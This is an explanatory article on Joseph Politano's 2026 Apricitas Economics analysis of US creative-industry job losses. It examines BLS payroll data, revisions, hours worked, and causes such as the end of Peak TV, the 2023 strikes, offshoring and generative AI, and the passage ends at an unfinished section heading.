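# The Apricitas Economics analysis of AI and creative job losses in the United States

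## What did the Apricitas analysis say?

In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, published in the newsletter Apricitas Economics on 27 September 2026, the economics writer Joseph Politano analyzed employment in American media and arts. He found that the United States had lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries over four years, and asked how much of that loss was due to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example, in November 2022, near the start of those four years.

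The title borrows the term "creative class", which the urbanist Richard Florida coined in a 2002 book to describe scientists, engineers and many other professionals as well as artists. Politano looks more narrowly at film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, publishing, and design, with the performing arts and museums as an in-person comparison group.

Politano started the newsletter out of boredom with a job at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces the employment figures behind the analysis, according to Money's *Joey Politano* (2022). It had 17,000 subscribers in late 2022 and more than 80,000 by September 2026. Big Think's author page, *Joseph Politano*, includes an earlier piece that opens by claiming AI "is not going to cause a rise in unemployment" and has probably increased American employment. That claim is about the whole economy, so it doesn't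 contradict a finding that a few industries are shrinking, but it makes Politano an unlikely source for an alarmist reading.

### The job counts

The figures count payroll jobs. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of employers how many people they have on the payroll, and scales up the answers to the whole country. The survey leaves out self-employed people, and much creative work is freelance. The total includes a camera assistant on a studio's payroll for a six-week shoot while the shoot lasts, but it doesn't change when a freelance illustrator loses every client.

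The bureau also sorts these jobs by the employer's industry, not by the worker's occupation. A film studio's accountant counts as a film job, while a graphic designer at a bank counts as a banking job. A count of jobs at media companies therefore mostly measures how those companies are faring, and only indirectly how artists, writers and designers are. This matters for arguments about AI because AI takes over tasks, and tasks belong to occupations. Otis College (2026), an art and design school in Los Angeles, reported that in California, the creative occupations most exposed to AI had grown since 2022 while the state's creative economy as a whole contracted. (AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. It does not measure jobs lost.)

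The Apricitas analysis claimed that creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including roughly 50,000 in the last year. Politano saw no sign of the decline easing, because losses had held at around that yearly rate and had sped up in recent months.

Politano called this "one of the worst stretches for media employment in modern US history". Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought losses of similar intensity and duration. In a recession, media companies cut staff because advertisers and households spend less. There was no general recession between 2022 and 2026, so something more specific to these industries must explain the fall.

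Nearly half of the loss came from film and sound recording. Politano wrote that film and television had lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of the sector's total, and that employment in the summer of 2026 was close to its lowest point in 30 years. Written publishing came next, with more than 70,000 jobs lost. These figures are all minimums, so the split is approximate, but film and publishing together seem to account for about five-sixths of the total. That leaves perhaps 30,000 lost jobs across broadcasting, streaming, graphic design and the rest.

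This concentration is in slight tension with Politano's point that nearly every part of media has lost jobs at some time. Both can be true, because several of those sectors lost rather few jobs. The size of the overall decline depends mainly on two industries, each with a troubled history of its own.

### The reasoning about AI

Politano gave neither a percentage nor a range for AI's share of the job losses, and the question mark in the article's title reflects that uncertainty. Politano noted that the losses coincided with the rise of AI, explained why a firmer answer is hard to get, and made one comparison that points towards AI.

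The jobs disappeared during the same years that AI systems became able to produce novels, photorealistic images and imitations of recorded music in bulk and at very low cost. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused the losses, because many other things happened to media companies in the same period.

Politano's first explanation for why the share is hard to establish was that media firms are "decidedly coy" about how they use AI. This is partly because they fear a public backlash and partly because of copyright, which Politano considered the more important reason financially. American law grants copyright only to works with a human author, so a studio that said a film was largely made by AI would cast doubt on its own right to stop others from copying it. If firms have good reasons to keep quiet, their silence is poor evidence that AI has had no effect, but it also leaves researchers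 without the records that would show the effect directly.

The other difficulty is that several rival causes have been at work simultaneously. Politano named three:

- consolidation in Hollywood, where merging companies cut duplicate staff
- the offshoring of production to other countries
- the move of audiences from traditional media to creators on social media

Politano treated the losses in publishing as the continuation of a decline in newspaper and magazine jobs that technology has been driving since long before generative AI. In broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, the recent losses followed years of relative calm, which is at least the pattern one would expect if something new had arrived. By this standard, the losses in publishing, the second-largest source, are weak evidence about AI's effect, and the sectors where the timing is more suggestive are mostly small.

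Politano wrote that "perhaps the clearest evidence" of AI's influence was that every digital part of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was still growing at a healthy pace. AI can generate a song or a poster, but it can't put a band on a stage or a painting on a museum wall. A weak arts economy should hurt both groups, whereas AI should mainly hurt the digital side, where the losses occurred. But consolidation, offshoring and social media also mainly hurt the digital side, so the comparison is better at ruling out a general slump in demand for entertainment than at singling out AI, and the word "perhaps" suggests that Politano knew this.

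### Four ways AI can reduce jobs

In creative industries, "AI took the job" could plausibly describe at least four chains of events, which show up differently in the data. AI does the worker's tasks in only some of them.

The most familiar way AI can take creative work is by doing the task itself, as when a client who would have paid an illustrator uses an image generator instead. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026), in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会*, reported a British survey that tried to measure this. The Association of Illustrators heard from 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Clients had asked 36% of the respondents to trace, alter or redraw an AI-generated image, and 31% had come under pressure to accept lower fees. These are illustrators' own reports, and an illustrator can't always know why a commission went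 elsewhere. The association warned against blaming AI for all of the profession's trouble, since a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets had also done harm. Because so many illustrators are self-employed, Politano's total would mostly miss an equivalent loss in the United States.

AI can also draw viewers away from films and television shows, even if studios don't use it. Politano wrote that these were losing watch time to user-uploaded material, a growing share of which is made partly or wholly with AI. Less watching means less revenue from subscriptions and advertising, and eventually fewer productions and smaller crews. In the payroll figures, this would look the same as an ordinary fall in demand for television.

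A third possibility is that AI diverts budgets. A company that spends heavily on software and computing has less left for staff, whether or not the software can do their work. In February 2026 Politano reported that American spending on software, computers and data centres had passed $1 trillion. That figure covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show whether any particular publisher or studio laid people off to pay for computing.

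Finally, AI can discourage hiring. An employer who expects AI to handle part of a job soon may leave a vacancy open or merge two posts into one. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, noted that human resources executives see AI's effects most in merged roles and avoided hiring, at least in jobs where AI can automate many tasks. Payrolls then shrink without announced layoffs, as people retire or leave. This can happen even before the technology works well, because employers are acting on what they expect it to do.

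Displacement is the loss of paid work because AI does it instead, including when employers leave posts empty because AI can do the task. Jobs also disappear when audiences leave or budgets are diverted, but that is not displacement in this sense. So two people could agree on every fact about the industry and still differ widely on how much of the job loss is due to AI, because one counts only displacement and the other counts everything.

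The distinction also makes Politano's rival causes harder to separate. He lists social media creators as an alternative explanation to AI, yet many of them now make their videos with AI tools. If a viewer gives up a cable drama for partly AI-generated clips, both causes contribute to the resulting job loss. An estimate that treats them as separate will probably either miss this loss or count it twice.

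### The press coverage

Earlier that month, on 8 September, Axios (2026) had reported that the information sector had lost 370,000 jobs, or about 12%, since its peak in 2022. This wider category includes telecommunications, data processing and web hosting as well as media, and film and sound recording accounted for about a third of its losses. Axios called it "tempting to blame AI" and acknowledged that the technology was starting to affect hiring and firing, but said the full story was more complicated. The causes it listed overlap with Politano's. Two of them, the end of the boom in streaming content and the reversal of a burst of hiring after the pandemic, help explain why the decline started when it did. If employment was unusually high in 2022, a count that starts there will show a larger fall than one that starts in, say, 2019.

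Politano's article drew much more attention, but only some of the coverage kept its caveats. Gil (2026) kept them in *Creative Jobs Have Plummeted Amid the AI Boom*, a report for the technology site Gizmodo, writing that Politano "doesn't conclusively state" that AI was responsible for all the lost jobs and going through the other possible causes. The word "amid" in the headline means only that the job losses and the AI boom happened at the same time.

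Gil also covered Politano's discussion of the technology sector, which added nearly 300,000 jobs in 2022 before entering what Politano described as its longest labour-market downturn. The sector uses AI heavily, but its companies also hired very fast just before they began to shrink, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused. Politano's account of the history of the arts was more hopeful. Musicians responded to online piracy and streaming by relying on tours and merchandise, and BookTok, the community of readers who recommend books on the video app TikTok, unexpectedly helped to revive book sales after years of struggle. Politano thought AI might have similar "totally unpredictable spillovers" for concerts, museums or other forms of art.

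The technology site Futurism took a harder line on the same day in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The article repeated Politano's totals accurately, but they can't support its headline, because the bureau's employer survey counts jobs and does not record why they disappeared. Wilkins mentioned a general decay in the labour market but left out consolidation, offshoring and competition from social media. Wilkins also described the four years as the period since ChatGPT's release, which is slightly inaccurate. The difference matters for film and television production, where employment peaked in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The article also reported that employment with independent artists had dropped steeply even as museums and the performing arts grew, which complicates the split between digital and in-person work.

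Other outlets made the claim sound more certain. InternetUA's *Зникло понад 200 тисяч робочих місць* (2026), a Ukrainian report that drew on Gil's article, kept the caveat in its text but ran under a headline stating that AI had caused the sharp fall in employment. The American public-radio programme Marketplace discussed the analysis on 8 October in a segment titled *What AI is doing to jobs in creative fields* (2026). The title assumes that AI is having an effect, and the segment's one-line summary gave the 200,000 figure without mentioning any of the other causes.

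Fortune asked Richard Florida to respond to the analysis, and Catherina Gioino reported in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* (2026) that he doubted both the count and the conclusion. Florida divides work into manual, cognitive and social kinds. He believes that AI is automating the first two and making social skills more valuable, which should favour the big cities where people with those skills gather. In his view, AI would make "certain kinds of creative work more valuable" rather than eliminate creative jobs. This is a forecast about what kinds of work will pay, and it could be right even if all of Politano's job counts are correct.

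Florida said of Politano's job counts, "I'm not sure his numbers are right." Gioino checked the official data and found a loss of roughly 189,000 jobs across film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, and publishing. That total is close to Politano's, but it includes about 40,000 lost publishing jobs, compared with Politano's 70,000.

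## How many creative jobs has America lost?

Official data support a loss of roughly 200,000 payroll jobs in creative industries since 2022, close to the totals Politano and Gioino each reached. The figures are largely consistent for film but not for publishing, and the total could shift by tens of thousands when the Bureau of Labor Statistics next corrects its data. The decline in film looks considerably worse when measured in hours of work than in jobs.

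### How the bureau counts jobs

Both totals rest mainly on Current Employment Statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers. The survey goes to about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*. Many of these have several workplaces, and the bureau counted 629,806 workplaces in the sample in March 2025, with 26% of all employees outside farming. The bureau uses models to estimate employment at businesses it can't survey, such as those that have just opened.

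The result counts jobs, not people. Someone with two jobs counts twice, according to the data guide *United States*. This matters in film, where a technician may finish one production and start another within the same pay period.

The industry codes are broader than their names suggest. Film and sound recording includes cinemas as well as studios, postproduction houses, distributors and record companies. Cinemas had 116,900 jobs in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), or about a third of the sector. The bureau's profile of the sector, *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, lists 4,060 cashiers alongside 39,270 producers and directors.

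The figure for publishing is even more misleading. The bureau explains in *Publishing Industries (except Internet)* that the category includes software as well as newspapers, magazines, books and directories. The whole category had about 900,000 jobs in the spring of 2026, but newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers had only 229,500 in 2025, according to the annual series *Employment for Information*. The monthly figure for "publishing" therefore mostly reflects jobs at software companies and is a poor measure of jobs for writers and editors.

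### The total, sector by sector

| Sector | Jobs lost, Politano | Jobs lost, Gioino |
|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | more than 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Written publishing | more than 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Broadcasting and streaming | no separate figure | 29,000 |
| Design | no separate figure | left out |
| All of these | more than 200,000 | 189,000 |

Gioino's figure for film is a loss of about 120,000 jobs, or 27%, from August 2022 to August 2026. That implies the sector started with about 445,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 324,600 in August 2026, which is consistent with a loss of that size.

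Politano said film and television had lost "nearly one-third" of their jobs, probably because he was counting a narrower group of employers. Gioino's 27% covers the whole sector, including cinemas, where employment has barely changed since the summer of 2022. Employment in film and video production alone fell by a third, from 277,800 jobs in August 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

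Production doesn't fit Politano's description perfectly either. If a loss of just over 100,000 jobs is nearly a third of the total, there were a little over 300,000 jobs at the start. That is more than production had, even at its peak, and far fewer than the 445,000 in the whole sector. Politano doesn't name the series, so the rounding may just be loose. The statement that film accounts for nearly half of all the losses is similarly loose. If film lost 120,000 jobs, the total would have to be more than 240,000, which is consistent with "more than 200k" but higher than that phrase suggests.

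The disagreement about publishing is larger. Gioino used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series for newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers, which fell from 269,700 jobs in 2022 to 229,500 in 2025. This comparison covers three years of decline, while Politano's covers four. The series was falling by about 13,000 jobs a year, so a fourth year at the same pace would bring the loss to about 54,000.

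Part of the remaining gap may come from the self-employed, whom the annual series includes. A newspaper reporter who loses a staff job and goes freelance drops out of the payroll count but can stay in the annual series. If many people did this, payrolls would show a larger loss than the annual series. It is hard to say whether this could explain another 16,000 jobs or more. Software could also explain some of the gap if Politano's figure includes any of it, although the phrase "written publishing" suggests that it doesn't.

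Broadcasting's loss is the mildest of the three. In *All Employees, Broadcasting and Content Providers*, the bureau put employment at 334,000 in December 2025, so a loss of 29,000 is about 8%. These totals don't account for growth elsewhere in the arts, such as the 67,000 jobs that Gioino found performing arts and spectator sports had added over the same four years.

### Revisions to the data

The bureau publishes a first estimate within about three weeks and revises it over the next two months as more employers reply. Once a year it makes a much bigger correction, known as a benchmark revision, in which it replaces its survey estimate for March with a count based mainly on state unemployment insurance records. Nearly all employers must report their staff numbers to the state agencies that keep these records, which cover about 97% of the jobs the survey is meant to measure.

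*BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the bureau then adjusts the other months. The bureau assumes that the error built up steadily since the previous March and spreads the correction over the months between. For later months, it applies the changes found by the survey to the corrected March level. A single revision can therefore alter the apparent timing of a decline as well as its size.

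The February 2026 revision cut total employment for March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The revision to film and sound recording was far larger as a share of employment. In December 2025, the bureau's monthly series *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put November employment at 392,000. Two months later, the bureau put it at 349,500. The later figure is not seasonally adjusted, so the comparison is inexact, but the revision seems to have removed about 40,000 jobs from the count, more than a tenth of the industry.

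The revised data show that film employment kept shrinking after 2023. Before the revision, employment in November 2025 looked almost the same as in August 2023, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 390,000 jobs in the middle of the Hollywood strikes. That suggested the industry had shrunk abruptly in 2023 and then stabilized. The revision also raised the estimated loss between August 2022 and November 2025 from a little over 50,000 jobs to roughly 95,000.

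The correction also means that comparing a saved copy of the old data with the new series overstates job losses. The old series showed 399,200 film jobs in August 2025, and the new one shows 324,600 in August 2026. Much of that difference of about 75,000 comes from the correction.

The next revision may instead reduce the estimated losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), published on 28 August, that it had undercounted the information sector by 87,000 jobs in March 2026. This 3% error was the largest in percentage terms for any major sector. The bureau hasn't broken the error down by industry, and the official figures won't change until February 2027. If the undercount were spread evenly across the sector, the correction would add only about 10,000 jobs to film and sound recording. Even if all 87,000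 jobs were in film, broadcasting and written publishing, which is very unlikely, Gioino's count would still show more than 100,000 lost jobs.

Errors of this size are fairly normal for the information sector. Between 2014 and 2024, its annual benchmark errors were as large as 3%, sometimes up and sometimes down, while the error for total employment never exceeded 0.4%. For March 2024, the bureau overcounted the sector by 63,000 jobs. The sector is broader than the group of industries Politano counted, but the error is still larger than the loss of 50,000 jobs a year that he reported. An apparent speedup or slowdown in creative job losses in a particular year is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

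Politano wrote in September 2026 that the losses had accelerated and showed no sign of easing. The information sector lost 21,000 jobs in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Earnings Summary Table B*, but 11,000 in September and only 1,000 in October. Employment in film and sound recording rose from 322,300 in June, which Gioino noted was the lowest level since 1995 outside the pandemic, to 328,400 in October. Employment in movies and music rose again in November, even as American employers overall shed 6,000 jobs, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

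Publishing has had no such recovery. Employment fell from 893,400 jobs in June to 880,000 in October, according to the bureau's *All Employees, Publishing Industries*, although software companies may account for much of the decline. The September and October figures are all preliminary.

### Jobs and hours

The payroll survey misses the self-employed, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity data include them. Those data show 532,600 jobs in film and sound recording in 2022. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* lists 444,000 employees for the same year. The difference suggests that roughly one job in six belonged to a self-employed person, though the two agencies' methods may not match exactly.

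For motion pictures and video, without sound recording, there are three ways to measure the change between 2022 and 2025:

- Payroll jobs in production and cinemas, averaged over each year, fell by about 21%.
- All jobs, including self-employment, fell by about 16%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes this series as an index, which went from 100.0 to 84.1.
- Hours worked fell by about 28%, from 783.9 million to 565.3 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Information*.

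Payroll jobs fell faster than total jobs, which suggests that self-employment held up better, perhaps because some people who lost staff jobs began to work for themselves. But a freelance film editor whose bookings halve is still counted as having one job, and the loss appears only in hours worked. Across the industry, average hours per job fell by about 14%.

Hours worked are probably the better measure for people who depend on this work for a living, and by that measure the decline looks nearly twice as severe as it does in the broad job count. Weekly hours in film and sound recording were already short. Employees averaged 24 to 26 hours a week in the summer of 2026, compared with more than 34 in the private sector as a whole.

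In 2023 the film and sound recording industry's labour input fell by 14.8% while its output rose by 3.7%, and output per hour jumped by 21%. Strikes stopped much filming that year, but studios could still earn money from films and series they had already made. The resulting pattern in the productivity data is easy to mistake for automation. In 2024 output fell by 1.4%, and growth in output per hour slowed to 6.7%.

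The unemployment rate is a less useful check. Among people whose last job was in film and sound recording, it rose from 7.9% in July 2026 to 19.3% in October, while payrolls barely changed. The rate comes from a household survey that probably includes too few film workers to give a reliable monthly figure.

### The choice of starting year

Film production employment was near a high point in 2022, so the size of its decline depends on the starting date. Production companies had 244,800 payroll jobs in February 2020, just before the pandemic, and 33,000 more by August 2022. By February 2026, they had lost 92,600 jobs from the 2022 level, but 59,600 from the 2020 level. About a third of the loss since 2022 is therefore the reversal of a short boom.

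Cinemas, by contrast, lost most of their jobs when the pandemic closed them and had recovered only partly by 2022. Production and cinemas together have lost about 97,000 jobs since August 2022 and 87,000 since February 2020. The totals are similar, but cinemas account for nearly a third of the loss since 2020 and less than a twentieth of the loss since 2022. Generative AI can't explain cinema jobs that disappeared in 2020, so August 2022 is a fairer starting point for judging AI's effect, provided that one allows for the boom in production.

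Including the self-employed makes 2022 look less exceptional. Film and sound recording then had 522,900 jobs in 2019, 532,600 in 2022 and 453,300 in 2025, a fall of 13% since 2019 and 15% since 2022. The 2025 figure is almost the same as that for 2014, so the industry has lost about a decade of growth. The number of employees on payrolls has fallen to an even earlier level. In 2026 it was well below the 376,000 to 402,000 that the Bureau of Economic Analysis counted in each year from 1998 to 2006.

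Written publishing has lost many jobs, whichever year this century the count starts from. Employment fell from 833,000 in 2000 to 269,700 in 2022, or about 5% a year, and continued to fall at about that rate through 2025.

### Richard Florida's doubt

Gioino quoted Florida as saying he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right, but the quote doesn't identify which ones. Politano's total holds up reasonably well. Extending Gioino's publishing series by one more year at its recent pace would raise her count from 189,000 to a little over 200,000, before adding any losses in design. Politano's total doesn't depend on his higher estimate for publishing, which has the least support of his numbers.

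The February 2027 revision could still make "more than 200,000" an overstatement. If the undercount in the information sector applies evenly across the sector, the revision would reduce the loss in film, broadcasting and written publishing by about 25,000 jobs. The total loss would then be below 200,000, but still severe.

Florida has better grounds for doubting that these numbers describe the creative class, since he defines it by occupation and the payroll survey sorts jobs by industry. The loss among people who do creative work could be larger or smaller than the loss of 200,000 jobs at media companies.

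## Why did film and television lose so many jobs?

Film and television production lost jobs mainly because studios and streaming services ordered fewer shows. The decline began in late 2022, before any AI system could make usable video, and more than half of the jobs lost by early 2026 were already gone by January 2023. The writers' and actors' strikes caused another steep drop that year, much of it temporary. AI is a plausible cause only of the decline since early 2024, and there is little evidence that it contributed before about the end of 2025.

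### The timing test

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly count of payroll jobs in film and video production, which excludes cinemas and record companies, is the best series for dating the decline. Employment peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and was 185,200 in February 2026, a loss of 103,900 jobs. Employment fell in three stages, with partial recoveries after the first two.

| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change |
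|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 289,100 | 233,400 | −55,700 |
| January to April 2023 | 233,400 | 251,800 | +18,400 |
| April to October 2023 (strikes from May) | 251,800 | 204,100 | −47,700 |
| October 2023 to February 2024 | 204,100 | 232,800 | +28,700 |
| February to November 2024 | 232,800 | 196,800 | −36,000 |
| November 2024 to February 2026 | 196,800 | 185,200 | −11,600 |

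AI can't explain the first drop. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the bureau counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of each month, so the January count came about six weeks later, with the Christmas holidays in between. ChatGPT produced only text at the time, and most jobs in the production industry involve building, lighting, filming, editing or organizing things.

Usable video tools came later. The generators of 2023 made silent clips a few seconds long. OpenAI demonstrated its video model Sora in February 2024 but didn't release it to the public until that December. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge, 2026) dates both Sora 2 and the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood to September 2025. By March 2026, *中国AIがハリウッドの仕事を根こそぎ奪う衝撃* (Kyogoku, 2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, was describing alarm over AI footage in which famous Hollywood actors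 appeared to perform together. A producer could have replaced an occasional shot with generated video in 2024, but replacing whole scenes was hardly practical before 2025.

Employment in February 2024 was almost exactly where it had been in January 2023, because recoveries before and after the strikes roughly offset the jobs lost during them. The lasting losses were about 56,000 jobs in the winter of 2022–23 and almost 48,000 since February 2024. Three-quarters of the later losses had occurred by November 2024, the month before Sora's release. Only 11,600 jobs, about 11% of the total loss, disappeared during the 15 months in which the public could use Sora or its successors.

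AI's share could be larger than that 11%. AI tools for scripts, still images and visual effects were in use before Sora, and some employers may have held off hiring because they expected better ones. The figure is also a net change, so AI could have removed more jobs while another part of the industry recovered. But the decline slowed as the tools improved, and one would expect it to have sped up if AI had been the main cause.

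The bureau marks the February 2026 figure as preliminary, and it may be a little low. The January figure was 200,200, and an industry this size rarely loses 15,000 jobs in a month without a strike. Averaging December through February gives 190,700, which would make the loss since the peak about 98,000. But employment in the wider film and sound recording sector kept falling until June, so the low February figure probably wasn't just noise.

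### The drop in the winter of 2022–23

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't explain the winter drop. In its commentary on the series, it cites the pandemic, the resulting shortage of film releases and the strikes. But the industry had recovered all its pandemic losses by 2022, and the writers didn't strike until 2 May 2023.

The drop wasn't visible at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (February 2023) reported that employment in the whole information sector had "changed little" in January, with a loss of 5,000 jobs. The current series shows film and video production alone losing 35,700 that month. Both could be right only if the rest of the sector gained about 30,000 jobs, which is unlikely, so most of the drop must have entered the data later, through late replies from employers or revisions.

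An older version of the data also supports this. Plunkett Research's *Employment in Selected Information & Entertainment Industries, U.S.* puts production employment at an average of 285,600 in 2022 and at 246,800 in September 2023. The current series gives about 280,100 and 208,200. Revisions therefore lowered the 2022 average by only about 5,500 jobs but the September 2023 figure by nearly 39,000, although the older September figure is not seasonally adjusted, so the comparison is inexact.

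The abrupt fall in the revised series is harder to explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics spreads its routine annual correction evenly over 12 months, which should produce a gradual change. A change in classification could produce a sudden drop, because a company that moves from one industry code to another takes all its jobs with it. The bureau did switch to a new edition of the industry codes with the January 2023 figures. It sometimes rebuilds an industry's history after such a switch to remove the artificial break, but it didn't list film among the industries rebuilt in its revision of March 2024 employment. Reclassification may therefore have caused the drop, but this is unproven.

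Filming permits offer a check that doesn't depend on payroll data. FilmLA, the film office for Los Angeles, counts "shoot days", each giving one crew permission to film on location during a 24-hour period. FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026) shows television shoot days falling 36%, from 4,470 in the first quarter of 2022 to 2,868 in the first quarter of 2023. Drama and reality television both fell by about two-fifths. Commercials fell by more than a fifth, while feature films barely changed, going from 594 days to 595.

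Work really did fall that winter, at least in Los Angeles, and it fell most in television. Total shoot days in the city were down 24% on the year, which is consistent with the 15% fall in national production employment in the payroll data.

The permits suggest a more gradual decline, though. Television shoot days in the last quarter of 2022 were already 24% below their level a year earlier. FilmLA reported at the end of 2024 that reality television had declined year on year for nine consecutive quarters, so that decline began in the autumn of 2022. The fall in jobs probably took about six months, rather than the two shown in the payroll data. This makes AI an even less likely cause, because ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that time.

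### The end of Peak TV

The most likely cause of the winter drop is the end of Peak TV, the boom in scripted series funded by streaming services. The services ordered expensive originals to win subscribers from one another, and investors tolerated the losses for a few years. According to Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), subscription revenue didn't cover the cost of production, and companies then cut their budgets substantially and made far less new material.

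The timing of the job losses fits cuts by streaming services. Netflix announced in April 2022 that it had lost subscribers for the first time in more than a decade, and its rivals soon came under pressure to show profits. A series usually starts filming several months after a service orders it, so cuts made in the middle of 2022 would affect crews towards the end of the year.

The number of streaming series Americans made more than doubled during the boom, from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, and then fell by 23% to 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County analysis that the Santa Monica Daily Press covered (Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*).

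Reality television went through the same cycle, but more sharply. Its shoot days in Los Angeles rose from 3,484 in 2019 to 10,049 in 2022, then fell to 3,440 in 2025. That fall accounts for nearly two-fifths of the shoot days the city lost after 2022. It is also evidence against AI as the cause, because programmes that people watch to see real people are among the hardest kinds of television to generate.

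The end of Peak TV can't explain all of the job losses. If the industry had simply returned to normal after a boom, employment should have settled near its old level. Instead, production employment averaged about 193,000 in 2025, down from 244,000 in 2019, even though there were still 59% more streaming series than in 2019.

The count covers only streaming, which explains part of the gap. It leaves out cinema films and the broadcast and cable series that streaming partly replaced. A streaming season of eight or ten episodes also gives a crew less work than a network season of 22. These changes could account for much of the gap, but so could production abroad, smaller crews or AI.

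### The strikes

The Writers Guild of America was on strike from May to September 2023, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, from July to November. Camera operators, carpenters and caterers also lost work, though few of them belonged to either union. Studios can't film scripted series without actors, and they soon run out of scripts without writers.

The strikes nearly stopped scripted television filming in Los Angeles. The city had 12 shoot days for television drama in the third quarter of 2023, down from 1,198 a year earlier, and two for comedy. Reality television, which relies less on the two unions' members, had 2,166. Nationally, production employment fell by 47,700 jobs between April and October.

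Much of the decline during the strikes was temporary. Employers added 28,700 production jobs in the four months after October 2023, and television drama in Los Angeles recovered to 720 shoot days in the first quarter of 2024, compared with 762 a year earlier. Both then began to fall again. The near-full recovery in filming suggests that the strikes did not directly cause lasting damage and that the later decline had other causes.

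The strikes may still have had indirect effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says they contributed to a downward trend that lasted into 2026. A long shutdown gives studios time to cancel marginal projects and workers a reason to find other careers. Gioino reported that about 41,000 film and television workers left the Los Angeles industry between 2022 and 2024, partly because of the strikes. Some have presumably not returned, but a shortage of workers would tend to raise wages and leave jobs unfilled, and there is little sign of either in Los Angeles, where filming has kept shrinking.

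AI played a small part in the strikes, since both unions wanted limits on its use. In that sense, AI caused a few of the job losses in 2023, but through a dispute over what it might do later rather than by doing the workers' jobs.

### Tax credits and production abroad

Governments compete for filming by refunding part of what a production spends locally. If a state or country refunds 30%, a studio that spends $50 million there gets $15 million back, which can easily exceed the cost of flying in the cast. Crews in the place the studio leaves lose the work, even if the studio makes as many films as before.

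Los Angeles has been losing film work for decades. Feature filming there peaked at 13,980 shoot days in 1996 and had fallen to 2,403 by 2024, according to the California State Assembly. Recent losses have been faster and broader, with total shoot days falling 46%, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. These figures exclude work on certified sound stages and count a small reality crew the same as a large drama crew, so they track filming in the city better than employment.

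Employment in Los Angeles County's film and television industry fell somewhat less. According to Hall, it averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% below its 2022 peak. The county's analysts attributed more than three-quarters of the decline in cinema films since 2019 to lost market share, meaning that producers made the films elsewhere. The county also missed most of the growth in American streaming series. Its share fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025, while its number of series rose only from roughly 90 to roughly 98.

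When productions move, the national job count falls only if they go abroad. A series that moves from Los Angeles to Atlanta shifts jobs from California to Georgia without changing the American total.

The rest of the country lost jobs too, so moves within the country can't be the main cause. The county's figures imply a loss of about 53,000 jobs since 2022. National production employment fell by about 87,000 between its 2022 and 2025 averages. If the two counts cover roughly the same employers, the rest of the United States lost around 34,000 jobs, or a quarter of its production jobs. New York also lost a quarter of its film jobs, according to Gioino.

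Production abroad is probably a substantial cause of the job losses, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Masunaga (2026), in *LA sees 16% drop in film and TV shoot days*, listed competition from other countries and other states, the strikes, the pandemic and studios' spending cuts as causes. FilmLA likewise blamed the weak figures of 2024 on both departing productions and a contracting industry. Neither estimated how many jobs went overseas. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, reported that production spending was also falling internationally by late 2026, which made foreign competition a less complete explanation.

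California expanded its tax credit in July 2025 and had awarded credits to 119 projects by January 2026. If high costs were the only thing keeping productions away, the larger subsidy should have brought many of them back.

The subsidies have had modest results so far. Subsidized productions made up 40% of on-location shooting for scripted work in the third quarter of 2026, double the share a year earlier. Shoot days for television comedy rose from 79 to 193. But film and television shooting as a whole was about level with the previous year, so the subsidized projects mostly offset the loss of others.

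Total filming in Los Angeles continued to fall, with 7% fewer shoot days in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2026) reported 5,121 shoot days in the first quarter, which it presented as an increase because the previous quarter had been lower. *MyNewsLA* reported 4,711 for the second quarter in *Film, Television Projects Falter but Tax Credits Bring in New Work* (2026), and FilmLA counted 4,171 in the third. The departure of reality television drove the second-quarter decline while drama held up, according to Fuster (2026) in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits*. Drama employs far more people per shoot, so the fall in total shoot days probably overstates the harm to employment in 2026.

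The credit seems to have moved some work, which is evidence that costs matter. It hasn't produced a boom, perhaps because many subsidized projects haven't filmed yet, or because locations are now competing for less work.

### Mergers and online creators

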